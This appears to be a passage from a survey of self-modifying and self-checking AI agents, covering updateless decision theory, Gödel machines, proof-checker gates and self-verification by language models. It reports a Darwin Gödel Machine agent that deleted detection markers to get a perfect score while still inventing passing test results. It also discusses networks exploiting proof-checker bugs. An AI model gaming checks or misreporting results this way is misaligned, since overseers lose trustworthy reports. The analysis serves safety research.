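An agent built on a logical inductor may also want to replace its own decision theory. In an example from *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, an agent doesn't yet know a certain fact and expects to take the $10 whatever the fact turns out to be, but it might want to commit now to taking the $5. People do something similar when they refuse to answer a question even though they have nothing to hide, so that refusing won't give them away when they do have something to hide.

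### Deciding as if nothing had happened yet

By Demski and colleagues' definition, one agent trusts another if, given the opportunity, it doesn't prefer to modify the other. The two may be the same agent at different times, and whether one trusts the other depends on which modifications are available.

A standard example shows how an agent can fail to trust its later self. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses $10, so an agent following most decision theories would refuse. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average (half of $100 minus half of $10), so an agent that expects to refuse would want to rewire itself to pay.

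Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, removes this conflict by having the agent choose what it would have wanted to commit to in advance. It evaluates its options with its prior, the probabilities it had before it observed anything, and so it pays the $10. Dai proposed two versions:

- **UDT 1.0** chooses one action at a time. For the situation it is in, it picks the action with the highest expected payoff according to the prior.
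- **UDT 1.1** chooses a whole policy at once, meaning a list of what to do in every possible situation.

The difference matters when the agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose somebody asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is now the second time, and asks again. It knows the payoffs throughout:

| | The other press is green | The other press is red |
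|---|---|---|
| **Press green** | $10 | $0 |
| **Press red** | $0 | $5 |

UDT 1.1 compares the four possible policies and presses green both times. UDT 1.0 considers only the present press and has to estimate what the other will be. If p is the probability that the other press is green, pressing green is worth 10p dollars and pressing red is worth 5(1 − p) dollars, so red is better when p is less than one third. With p at 20%, for example, green is worth $2 and red $4.

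An agent that starts with this low opinion of its other self presses red both times and gets $5. Its low opinion turns out to be correct, but only because both selves held it. The agent also doesn't trust itself in Demski's sense. If it could press green the first time and rewire its second choice to green, it would do so and collect $10. (The calculation treats the two presses as separate choices. If the agent couldn't tell the first request from the second, both presses would follow from a single choice, and UDT 1.0 would pick green.)

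### Three theorems about self-modification

Demski and colleagues prove that, under various assumptions, neither version of UDT strictly prefers to modify itself. An agent that is indifferent between modifying itself and leaving itself alone might still do either.

The first theorem, about UDT 1.1, assumes that the payoff depends only on how the agent behaves, not on how it came to behave that way. Every policy that includes a self-modification then has a counterpart that leads to the same outward behaviour without one. For instance, the agent could pretend to solder its circuits and then act as the altered circuits would have. The two policies have the same expected payoff, so the self-modifying one can't be strictly better.

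This is a weak kind of trust, because UDT 1.1 makes all its decisions in one enormous calculation. Its later selves have no new thinking to do, so the agent never has to trust reasoning it can't already carry out. Demski and colleagues therefore consider UDT 1.0 more promising.

The second theorem covers UDT 1.0, with an extra assumption that rules out traps like the one with the buttons. Under this assumption, if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, each action in that policy must also look at least as good as the agent's actual action. The buttons violate the assumption when p is 20%, because pressing green twice is the better policy but each green press looks worse than a red one. The theorem follows easily from the assumption, perhaps too easily. Demski and colleagues object that the agent trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that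 it believes its own decisions are good", not because of how it makes decisions.

The third theorem makes the agent reason about its own decision procedure. Suppose that in the morning the agent could rewire itself to take a particular action in the evening. The theorem limits it to modifications of this kind, each of which fixes one choice in one other situation and can't force a further modification. The argument compares such a modification with simply choosing well in the morning and leaving the evening alone:

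1. Rewiring the evening choice is worth the same as a harmless look-alike action in the morning, on the supposition that the agent would take that evening action anyway. (This is another fairness assumption.)
2. That is worth no more than the best possible pair of morning and evening actions.
3. The best pair is worth no more than the best morning action, on the supposition that the evening action will be "whichever one belongs to the best pair". (Demski and colleagues call this assumption "Faith in Joint Argmax".)
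4. The evening action that belongs to the best pair is also the one that looks best by itself. (This assumption rules out coordination problems.)
5. The agent knows that in the evening it will choose whichever action looks best by itself, so supposing this changes nothing. The best ordinary morning action is therefore worth at least as much as the rewiring.

This agent only needs to know how it will decide in the evening, not what it will do. Step 4 fails with the buttons because green belongs to the best pair, but red looks best by itself.

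Step 3 is harder to accept. Suppose the agent estimates that taking action A in the evening would be worth 7. It also knows that its evening self will take the best action, but it hasn't worked out which action that is and estimates its value at 6. It would then rewire itself to take A, even if it would have chosen A anyway. The assumption prevents this by requiring the agent to value its evening self's choice at least as highly as A. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and concede that it comes close to requiring the agent to predict its own actions.

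The argument also uses probabilities about the agent's own probabilities, which brings back the difficulty with G. Demski and colleagues suggest using the framework of Christiano and his co-authors for this, but note that no computer could feasibly run that framework. They call the theorems preliminary sketches and the limits on self-modification severe. Any realistic version will probably keep some limits, since an agent can't learn whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea until it has seen all the consequences.

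In *Understanding Trust project update*, Demski describes a second paper, "Communication & Trust", as an incremental improvement on the first. The first paper treats self-modifications as a special class of actions that always work as intended. In the second, every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, which is closer to the situation of a machine that might damage itself by accident.

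### Trust without knowing every consequence

The three theorems don't account for the time it takes to think. A real agent doesn't know all the logical consequences of its beliefs, and combining UDT with logical induction seems a natural way to allow for this. But under UDT the agent defers to its earliest beliefs, and the first probabilities a logical inductor assigns can be almost anything. An agent that kept every commitment it would have made on the first day would therefore be acting on its least reliable beliefs.

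Demski and colleagues use a variation on the coin toss to show what a better theory should do. The coin has an unknown bias, and the predictor first shows the agent some practice tosses. Whether the agent should use this evidence depends on what the predictor does after tails. If the predictor considers only what the agent would have done after seeing these same tosses, a UDT 1.1 agent uses them to estimate the bias, and pays if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent ignores them and always pays. Under a good theory, an agent would likewise use the results of further thinking unless it had a reason not to.

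Nobody has worked out how to do this. One difficulty is that UDT requires the agent to consider every state of belief it might end up in, but a sentence listing all of a logical inductor's prices is far longer than any sentence the inductor has priced so far. Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra rules for pricing such long sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that rules of this kind will lead to a more realistic tiling theorem, but they don't have one yet. In *Coherent Care*, Demski calls the need for a prior "a real cost of UDT" and leaves open which mathematical truths the prior should include.

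Eduard Kapelko tries to weaken step 3 of the third theorem in *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*. If the agent undervalues its evening choice by at most ε, it can prefer a modification by at most ε, because the error doesn't grow in later steps. Kapelko then considers an agent that repeatedly faces the same kind of decision and learns from the results. Under suitable conditions, the average error per round tends to zero, and so does the average strength of the agent's preference for modifying itself.

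A guarantee about average error is weak for decisions that the agent can't undo. An agent could badly misjudge a rewrite in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and its average error would still tend to zero. If it acted on just one of these mistakes, the agent that the theorem describes might no longer exist.

The conditions are also restrictive. One version of Kapelko's result requires that the agent's action in one situation give no information about its action in the other. It also requires that some action be best whatever the agent does in the other situation, which isn't true of the buttons.

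Another version drops both requirements but has the agent try every pair of ordinary actions repeatedly, at a rate that falls towards zero. This would handle the button problem, since the agent would eventually learn that pressing green twice pays $10. It would never have to try a self-modification, because the fairness assumption lets it test the look-alike action instead. However, this agent chooses the two actions as a pair, which makes it more like UDT 1.1. An agent that acts only once also can't experiment this way.

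Exploration can also undermine self-trust. An agent that is certain it will never take an action can't calculate the expected payoff given that action, because that requires dividing by zero. The usual remedy is to have the agent explore by occasionally acting at random. But *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* notes that its tiling argument fails if the agent explores, because the later self then doesn't always choose the best action. Kapelko avoids the problem only in the long run, by making exploration increasingly rare.

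All of Kapelko's results also assume that the agent and its modified successor share the same prices. A successor that learned separately would have its own prices, and the agent would need a reason to trust those too. Demski is now working on a version of this problem, according to MATS's *Abram Demski*. One logical inductor represents the progress of human science and philosophy, another represents the progress of AI, and the problem is when the first should trust the second.

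## Learned agents whose plans are checked by a separate program

A logical inductor is far too slow to run, and the theorems about self-trust assume that someone has written down the agent's decision rule. Many current AI agents are trained networks, and nobody can write down the rule such an agent will use to choose its plans. A designer can still get verified plans from a network by leaving the decision to a second program that is small enough to understand.

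### A machine that rewrites itself after a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an early design of this kind, a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with two parts, neither of which needs to be a network. One interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, even a poor one. The other, the proof searcher, looks for a replacement program together with a proof that switching to it would be useful.

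The machine reasons from six groups of axioms, which describe both the world and the machine itself:

- how the hardware changes from one time step to the next
- what each operation costs, and which inputs count as reward
- what the designer knows about the environment, which may be very little
- ordinary mathematics, including probability theory
- the initial contents of the machine's memory, including its own code
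- the utility function, usually the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life

The proof searcher tries out short programs that write proofs, and gives more time to those with a higher starting probability. In phase i, a program with probability p gets 2ⁱ × p steps, so one with probability 1/8 gets one step in phase 3, two in phase 4 and four in phase 5. If some program would find the right proof in f steps, the search needs at most a fixed multiple of f steps, but that multiple can be extremely large when the program's starting probability is low. With ten equally likely instructions, a particular program of 100 instructions has a starting probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

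These programs can write to the proof only through six built-in instructions, which can add an axiom or apply a rule of inference but can't insert an invalid step. One instruction copies part of the machine's current memory into the proof as a theorem, so the machine can use sensor readings and the results of computations it has already run. The copying needs care because reading a piece of memory can change it.

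Another instruction compares the last line of the proof with the target theorem:

the utility of switching at time t is greater than the utility of carrying on.

If the line matches and there is still time before t, the machine switches. It has no other way to start the replacement program.

"Carrying on" includes searching for better replacements, so the proof has to show that switching now is better than waiting for anything the searcher would find later. Schmidhuber calls every such rewrite globally optimal in this sense. His theorem assumes consistent axioms, but in general they need to be sound, because a consistent theory can still prove something false about utility.

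The target theorem compares two descriptions of the machine's memory that differ only in the bit that triggers the switch. The comparison resembles deleting the equation for the agent's choice in the five-and-ten problem, and guards against the same spurious proofs.

Schmidhuber adds that a proof of the target theorem automatically covers all later rewrites, since they also affect utility. This establishes what the proof must achieve, but not whether the machine can find it. In one of his examples, the best strategy is to press a lever forever, and the machine can easily prove that it should replace itself with a program that does so. That program never acts on another proof, so the machine doesn't have to trust any later proofs.

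He also expects the machine to prove easily that it should double the speed of part of its proof searcher. This looks harder than he expects, because the faster searcher would still act on proofs in the same theory, so the Löbian obstacle seems to return. If the machine's lifetime had a known limit, it could rule out every bad proof one by one, but that would take far too long.

### Replacing the proof with a test

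A Gödel machine has to ignore every improvement that it can't prove useful. An agent built around a language model would have to ignore nearly all improvements under this rule. For example, a new search tool may improve or worsen the model's results depending on the model's training, and no one has axioms from which to prove which will happen.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore tested each rewrite instead. Their system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and the Python code that gives it tools and instructions. The agent can edit the Python code, but the model stays fixed. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The agent reads the logs of its test results, proposes one improvement and writes it. The system then gives the new version a coding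 test and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The first agent solved 20.0% of the tasks that Zhang and colleagues used from SWE-bench Verified, a test based on existing software projects. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves a more precise editing tool and had learned to make several attempts and pick the best. The changes also helped a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks with the original code and 59.5% with the improved code.

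Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, reported a similar rise, from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified. Later systems have scored much higher. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites one that reached 78.3% on a 60-task subset and 93.3% on Polyglot.

A test score measures how well the new version does today, whereas the target theorem covers everything the machine will do later, including further rewrites. Zhang and colleagues assume that the score is a good guide to both present and later performance, because rewriting oneself is a coding task. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on two earlier systems. It compared the best score that any of an agent's descendants reached with the estimate the system had used when choosing agents. On SWE-bench, the correlation was 0.29 for the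 Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.44 for the system of Robeyns and colleagues. On Polyglot, it was 0.38 and 0.27. So an agent that scores well often has disappointing descendants, and the descendants of a mediocre agent may do well.

Wang and colleagues instead rate an agent by the pooled test results of the agent and all its descendants so far. This estimate had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63, even after they left out the branch that contained the best descendant, which would have given the answer away. They then ran all three systems from the same starting agent, with newer models than in the original experiments:

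| | SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | Polyglot | Processor time on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | 20.3% | |
| Robeyns and colleagues | 50.0% | 25.4% | 572 hours |
| Zhang and colleagues | 53.3% | 27.1% | 2,385 hours |
| Wang and colleagues | 56.7% | 30.5% | 347 hours |

On 60 tasks, the new method solved only two more than the Darwin Gödel Machine, so its saving in processor time is more impressive than its higher score. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, it raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%.

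Wang and colleagues also prove that a system with perfect knowledge of how well each agent's descendants will perform could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that proofs use no resources, that only the final agent matters, and that the system can repeat every test under the same conditions. Schmidhuber's machine runs only once and can't repeat anything. The theorem therefore applies to choosing a design in a laboratory and doesn't help an agent decide in the middle of its work whether a rewrite is safe.

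Two other projects change parts of the process that the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps fixed. In *Hyperagents* (2026), agents can also edit the procedure that produces their improvements. This matters outside coding, where being good at the task doesn't necessarily make an agent good at modifying itself. *The Red Queen hypothesis*, from the University of Cambridge, describes a system that improves the test as well, because an agent stops improving once it has learned everything a fixed test can measure. The system keeps its evaluator fixed during each phase and replaces it only with one that does better on trusted examples, so the method depends on those examples.

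### When an agent can change what the test measures

The Darwin Gödel Machine is also a clear example of a test going wrong. When the model's input grew very long, it sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result in plain text instead of using its tools. Some of these invented results reported that all tests had passed. Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 150 rounds to see whether it could fix this problem in itself. Their program marked each real tool use with special tokens, then checked the model's plain text for those tokens, since finding them there would mean the model was imitating a tool.

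One agent reached a perfect score of 2.0 after only two rewrites in its lineage. It had deleted the code that logged the markers, although it had been instructed to leave the markers alone. The model kept inventing results, but the detector found no imitated markers because there were none left to imitate. An honest attempt to remove invented tool results from the text scored 1.67. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and found this kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see the code.

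A statistical test can limit errors caused by chance, but it can't prevent this sort of failure. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) accept a rewrite only if the evidence is strong enough to keep the risk of error over the whole series of rewrites within a set limit. For example, a designer might allow a 5% chance of ever accepting a change for the worse, and give half of it to the first change, a quarter to the second, and so on. The total never exceeds 5%, however long the series. But by the twentieth change, the allowance is about one in 20 million, and the agent needs many more tests to stay within it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between accepting bad changes, missing good ones and running more tests. Their guarantee also covers only the stated objective, and the agent that deleted the markers did improve its stated score.

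### A network proposes and a checker decides

It is hopeless to prove that a rewrite will make a language model a better programmer, but many individual plans have simple proofs. A network can look for both the plan and the proof, using whatever tricks it has learned. The system around it then needs four parts:

1. **A formal language** that can express every action the agent may take and every goal it may have.
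2. **A model of the world**, written as axioms in that language.
3. **A fixed proof checker** that the network can't modify.
4. **A gate** between the network and the machinery. It passes on a plan only after the checker has accepted the proof, and it passes on exactly the plan that the proof is about.

Suppose a 100-litre tank contains 40 litres. While the valve is open, between 12 and 15 litres flow in each minute. The goal is to finish with at least 80 litres without ever exceeding 100.

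The network first proposes opening the valve for three minutes, with a proof that says this will add at least 40 litres. The checker rejects that line, because the axioms guarantee only 36. The network then proposes four minutes, with the following proof:

1. After n minutes, the tank contains between 40 + 12n and 40 + 15n litres.
2. After four minutes, it therefore contains at least 88 litres, which is enough.
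3. At no point in those four minutes does it contain more than 100 litres.

The checker accepts each line, and the gate opens the valve for four minutes. If the network had found no proof, the valve would have stayed shut. The designer has to make sure this default is safe too, which it might not be if the tank supplied a sprinkler system.

The proof doesn't mention the network, and its validity doesn't depend on what wrote it, so the system needs no model of how the network works. The checker also checks the actual proof, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise unless the plan itself relies on proofs that nobody has found yet.

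The checker accepts any plan that is proved to meet the goal, even a poor one. A network could submit a correct proof for an inefficient plan and leave out a more efficient one, much as the program in the five-and-ten problem passed on only proofs in favour of the $5 bill. If efficiency matters, the designer has to include it in the goal.

The checker's verdicts can also help train the network, since they reliably show which of its proofs were correct. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way to write proofs in Lean, a widely used proof assistant. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, taking up to three days on some of them. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and no checker could verify that the translations were correct.

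For simpler plans, an outside validator can replace the proof checker. It checks the plan step by step against a formal description of the actions. In experiments published by Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues in 2023, a validator called VAL reported the errors it found to GPT-4, which could try again up to 15 times. GPT-4 solved 82% of 50 block-stacking problems and 70% of 50 delivery problems. When the researchers disguised the block-stacking problems with misleading names, it solved only 10%.

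Current models are far stronger than GPT-4, but the network still proposes plans and the validator still checks them. The misleading names made the network much worse at finding plans without making the validator any more likely to accept a wrong one. Here the validator can check a plan by working through its steps, because each action has exactly one result. For the tank, where the flow can vary, it would have to track a range of levels, which amounts to the proof above.

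### A hundred and fifty-nine thousand lines and ten definitions

In the work on DupocBot and its relatives, Duclaux and colleagues wrote the definitions, the theorem statements and the overall plan, and left most of the rest to Anthropic's Claude models. In about two months, the project produced roughly 159,000 lines of Lean, with about 11,000 theorems and lemmas. Some 96,000 of those lines prove that the bots' theory can check its own proofs using a reasonable amount of resources.

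Few people will ever read all this, but nobody needs to in order to trust the results, because Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, verified every line. A model could waste time by submitting mistaken or deceptive proofs, but it couldn't get an invalid one past a correct kernel.

A sceptical reader still has to trust several things:

- the kernel, and the three standard axioms that Lean users normally accept
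- a library called Foundation, which defines basic notions of logic such as a formula and a derivation
- ten further definitions, which fix matters such as what a program plays and how to measure the length of a proof

The definition of length shows how much can depend on a single definition. A proof that a number with some property exists may include a written-out example, and Duclaux and colleagues count the symbols in that example toward the proof's length. If they hadn't, a proof could contain an example of any size without getting longer, so there could be infinitely many proofs "of at most k symbols" and DupocBot's search might never end. The kernel would still have checked theorems about this impossible program, because it doesn't test whether a definition suits its purpose.

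Lean lets an author cheat by writing "sorry" in place of a missing proof or by adding a convenient new axiom. Duclaux and colleagues confirmed that the project uses neither. The theorems about pairs of bots also have to follow a fixed template, which requires either a proved outcome for each pair or an explicit statement of the open question on which the outcome depends. This makes it hard for a language model to prove an easier theorem than the one people wanted.

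### What the checker leaves open

Suppose the designer of the tank forgets to write "without ever exceeding 100 litres" in the goal. The network may then propose opening the valve for ten minutes, with a correct proof that the tank will end up with at least 80 litres. The gate will approve the plan, and the room will flood. The agent that deleted its markers exploited the same kind of gap between what people wanted and what they had written down. A stronger checker can't close this gap, so somebody has to read the specification and notice what is missing. This is easier when there are ten definitions to read than when there are 159,000 lines.

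The model of the world can be wrong even when the goal is right. If the flow figures were in gallons rather than litres, the proof of the four-minute plan would still be correct, but the tank would overflow during the second minute. A cautious designer can weaken the axioms to make them more likely to be true. But if the flow might be anything from 5 to 20 litres a minute, no fixed time would work, because the valve would have to stay open for eight minutes to guarantee 80 litres and for no more than three to rule out an overflow. The network would need a different kind of plan, such as "close the valve when the gauge reads 85", and its proof would need an axiom about the gauge's accuracy.

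Finally, the checker may have a bug. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote in 2020 that people had found, on average, one critical bug a year in Coq, another widely used proof assistant. Such a bug can let someone prove a falsehood. Human mathematicians rarely stumble on one, but a network rewarded whenever the checker accepts its proof may well learn to exploit one. Running each proof through a second, independently written checker makes this much less likely, since both would need to have the same bug.

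Proof assistants can also help verify one another, and to some extent themselves. In 2006 John Harrison used HOL Light to prove that its own logic is consistent, either by leaving the axiom that an infinite set exists out of the logic being checked or by adding a stronger axiom to the system doing the proving. Sozeau and colleagues wrote a new checker for much of Coq's core language and proved in Coq that it follows the rules, but they had to assume that every computation in that language ends. Gödel's theorem makes some such assumption unavoidable, as Fallenstein and Kumar also found with HOL4.

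These proofs guard against programming mistakes, where the code does something the rules don't allow. They don't cover the compiler and processor that the checker depends on, the gate, or a valve that somebody can open by hand.

### Must an accurate, trusted system fall short of people?

A correct checker can still leave the agent with too few plans. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that every system that is both accurate and trusted must fail on some problems that people can solve. They use these words in a strict sense:

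- A system is **accurate** if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know".
- People **trust** it if they assume that it is accurate.
- It has **human-level reasoning** if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

Let A be a system that reads programs and tries to tell whether they always halt. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program G that takes two inputs, another program P and a record of A at work. G does the following:

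1. If the record isn't a genuine run of A on P, or doesn't end with the verdict "always halts", G stops.
2. Otherwise, G runs P on the same two inputs and then outputs something different from what P did.

If A is accurate, G always halts, because it only runs programs that A has correctly approved. But A can't approve G. If it did, somebody could give G its own code and the record of A's run. G would then start a copy of itself on the same inputs, which would start another copy, and so on forever, so A's approval would be wrong. A therefore has to output "don't know", even though anyone who trusts A can prove in a few lines that G halts. Making A random doesn't help, because a record of any possible run in which A approves G would start the same loop.

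G acts on A's approvals much as a successor acts on proofs in its parent's theory, and A can't approve G for much the same reason that the parent can't approve its successor. People can prove that G halts only because they make an extra assumption, that A is accurate, and a second AI system that made the same assumption could prove it too. The difference between A and people here therefore comes from that assumption and has little to do with being human. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that people reason better than machines in general, a view they attribute to the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose. If A is inaccurate, people who trust it may reach a false conclusion about G.

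The definition of human-level reasoning is also very demanding, since a system could solve every problem anyone has ever cared about and still miss it because of a single failure on G. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that their result concerns the worst case, but suggest that problems that refer to the system itself may become less unusual as AI systems grow more general. Extending A to handle G doesn't solve the problem, because the larger system has its own G. The theories T₁, T₂ and so on had the same problem.

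Allowing some errors doesn't remove the limit either. Suppose A can decline to answer, but when it does answer, its estimate of the probability that a program halts must be within 25 percentage points of the true probability. If A always halts, then some randomized program halts at least 99% of the time, but A never gives an answer for it.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the main result to planning by treating each step of a program as a move and halting as the goal. For any accurate, trusted system that gives the same answer every time, there is a planning problem with a short proof that no plan can work, yet the system answers "don't know". If the system also always finishes, there is another problem for which people can prove that a plan works, but the system can't find it. A gate that lets through only proved plans would run no plan in either case, so the valve would stay shut. In the second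 case the gate misses a good plan, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it to let a bad one through.

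## Language models that judge their own proofs and plans

A gate like the one on the tank needs a formal goal and a formal model of the world. Most of the work people give language models has neither. Nobody has axioms for proving that a research plan is worth following or that a chart is clear, so a proof checker can't approve either. Often the only judge available is the model itself or another copy of it.

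Such a model relies on an estimate of its own abilities instead of the provability predicate that the agents at the registers used. The estimate comes from training rather than a written definition, and it is sometimes wrong.

### A judgement in place of a proof

Suppose we give a language model a sentence φ and ask, "Can you prove this?", allowing only yes or no as an answer. Let Jφ mean that the model answers yes. If we fix the model's weights, the wording of the question and any random numbers the model uses, the same sentence always produces the same answer. The model is then an ordinary program, so T can express Jφ and, in principle, prove either Jφ or its negation for each φ, using a step-by-step record of the model's run.

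We can now ask which of the three derivability conditions J meets.

D1 requires that whenever T proves φ, T also proves that the model answers yes to φ. A single missed proof breaks this condition. The agent then passes up a plan that would have worked, and may misread the model's answer. Duclaux and colleagues distinguish three facts that are easy to confuse when a search fails: φ has no proof of at most k symbols, "not φ" has such a proof, and T proves that φ has no such proof. In a sound theory, the second and third each imply the first, but the first doesn't make φ false. A model that answers no only because it failed to find a proof hasn't established any of the three.

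D2 requires that if the model answers yes to "φ implies ψ" and yes to φ, it also answers yes to ψ. A model breaks this condition if it accepts "the tank gains at least 48 litres" and "if the tank gains at least 48 litres, it reaches the target", but rejects "the tank reaches the target". Even a perfectly coherent judge can break D2 if "yes" means "at least 90% sure". If it is 90% sure of φ and 90% sure that φ implies ψ, it may be only 80% sure of ψ.

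Breaking D2 has one advantage. In T, a single contradiction proves every sentence, but a model that accepts both φ and "not φ" may still reject many others. The harm is then local, such as when the agent may open the valve or keep it shut depending on which question it asked first.

D3 requires that if the model answers yes to φ, it also answers yes to Jφ, the sentence "the model answers yes to φ". A network can easily violate D3, because it can answer a question without being able to predict its own answer. An agent like this may turn down an arrangement that depends on its approving a certain plan tomorrow, even though it would approve the plan.

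False approvals don't break any of the three conditions. A model that answers yes to everything meets all three, as does the useless predicate "x = x". When the agent acts, it relies on Jφ → φ, the counterpart of the soundness schema, and a false approval breaks that implication.

More training can make these mistakes rarer but can't remove them all. The diagonalization lemma supplies a sentence D that is equivalent to "the model answers no to D":

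1. Suppose the model answers yes. T can trace the run and prove that it does, so T refutes D. The model has approved a false sentence.
2. Suppose the model answers no. T can prove this too, so T proves D. The model has missed a proof.

D is Gödel's sentence G with the model's answer in place of provability. T can leave G undecided without making a mistake, but the model has to answer, and "don't know" would count as a missed proof. For a real model, D would have to include a description of all the weights, which would make it far too long for the model to read, so the mistakes that matter in practice are more ordinary.

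### Why escaping Löb's theorem isn't enough

Löb's theorem doesn't apply to J because J doesn't meet the conditions. A good model answers no when asked whether it can prove that 91 is prime. T can prove what the model outputs on that run, so it also proves "if the model answers yes to '91 is prime', then 91 is prime", because the first half is false. A consistent T could not prove this with □ in place of J.

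Having the successor act on a model's judgement might seem to avoid the Löbian obstacle. The parent at the registers needed to prove □OK(m, n) → OK(m, n) for every pair that its successor might write, and Löb's theorem ruled that out. If the successor acts on a model's judgement instead of a proof, the parent needs JOK(m, n) → OK(m, n), and the theorem doesn't stop T from proving that for every pair.

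But the implication may be false, whereas every instance of the soundness schema is true for a sound theory. If the model approves the pair (3, 5), the corresponding instance for J is false, so a sound theory cannot prove it. To show that the model approves no wrong pair, someone would have to prove a general statement about billions of trained weights.

The other ways of escaping Löb's theorem come with some guarantee of accuracy. Rosser's and Feferman's predicates each break a condition but still pick out exactly the theorems of T, and a logical inductor's errors shrink in the long run because traders would otherwise profit from them. J breaks the conditions by being wrong, and nobody has proved a comparable theorem about a trained language model, so a designer has to measure how often the model is wrong.

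### What small error rates add up to

Suppose a plan has a hundred steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right. The chance that all hundred are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For the whole plan to have a 90% chance of being right, each step needs a chance of about 99.9%.

Independence is a strong assumption, and the plan would succeed more often if errors tended to occur together. If one misunderstanding caused all the errors, so that the steps were either all right or all wrong, the whole plan would be right 99% of the time. In the worst case, exactly one of 100 steps is wrong every time, so the plan never works even though each step is still 99% reliable. Per-step reliability is therefore a poor guide to whether a long plan will work unless somebody also measures how the errors are related.

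Judging whole plans leads to a different problem. Suppose only 1 in 1,000 of the plans a model proposes is sound. The judge approves 95% of sound plans and only 1% of unsound ones, which seems impressive. Out of 100,000 plans:

| | Number | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plans | 100 | 95 |
| Unsound plans | 99,900 | 999 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 approved plans, about 9%, are sound. The judge makes few mistakes, but it evaluates so many more unsound plans than sound ones that most of its approvals are wrong.

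An agent that judged one plan, and did nothing if the judge rejected it, would run an unsound plan about 1% of the time. But an agent that keeps proposing plans until one is approved will go through about 91 on average, and the plan it runs will be unsound 91% of the time. If the task is impossible, so that every plan is unsound, this agent will still run one after about 100 attempts on average.

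The search gets more dangerous if the agent learns from rejections. Suppose it revises each rejected plan to remove whatever the judge objected to, and the revisions raise the approval rate for unsound plans from 1% to 10% without making any more of them sound. Fewer than 1 in 100 approved plans would then be sound. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive, because any search that selects for approval also selects for the judge's mistakes.

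If half of the proposed plans were sound, about 99% of the plans the same judge approved would be sound. With the original planner, the judge could approve only about 1 in 10,000 unsound plans if 90% of the approved plans are to be sound. To show with 95% confidence that the judge meets this limit, the designer would have to test it on roughly 30,000 unsound plans without a single false approval.

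If a second judge has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent of the first's, about 90% of the plans that both approve are sound. But a copy of the same model may make the same mistakes, and if it makes exactly the same ones, the figure stays at 9%.

### When a model gains from checking its own steps

A model can also check each step and retry the ones it rejects. In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) work out when this improves the final answer. ("CoT" is chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer.) In their simplified setting, a problem takes n steps, a wrong step can't be repaired later, and each attempt at a step is right with probability μ. Without checking, the answer is right with probability μⁿ, the formula that gives the 37%.

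Now let a be the share of wrong steps that the model approves, and r the share of correct steps that it rejects. Each attempt ends in one of three ways:

- The model approves a correct step, with probability μ(1 − r).
- It approves a wrong step, with probability (1 − μ)a.
- It rejects the step and tries again.

If it can retry without limit, the step it finally approves is correct with probability

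μ(1 − r) / [μ(1 − r) + (1 − μ)a].

This is higher than μ exactly when a < 1 − r, so checking helps whenever the model approves correct steps more often than wrong ones. A judge that flipped a coin would have a = 1 − r and would change nothing.

A modest checker for the same hundred-step plan might approve 10% of wrong steps and reject 5% of correct ones. Each approved step would then be right about 99.9% of the time, and the chance that the whole plan is right would rise from 37% to about 90%, with only about six extra attempts. This is a strong argument for self-checking when the planner is already good and the errors are independent.

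But a judge can help without making the agent reliable. The judge that approved 1% of unsound plans and 95% of sound ones meets the condition easily, since its two error rates sum to 0.06. It raises the share of sound plans from 0.1% of all plans to 9% of approved ones, which is a large improvement, but most of the plans it approves are still unsound.

The formula also assumes that every retry has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier failures. But a model that fails at a step may have misunderstood the problem, in which case it will probably fail again. Yu and colleagues show that if rejected attempts are a sign of trouble like this, the limit on r has to be stricter.

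### Tiny networks that multiply and solve Sudoku

To test this, Yu and colleagues trained networks with 1, 4 and 16 million parameters, far fewer than current language models have. The networks are transformers, like those models, but use no natural language. One task was multiplication, one digit at a time. To multiply 27 by 34, for example, a network could rewrite 27 × 34 + 0 as 27 × 30 + 108 and then as 27 × 0 + 918. The other task was Sudoku, where each step fills in some blank cells.

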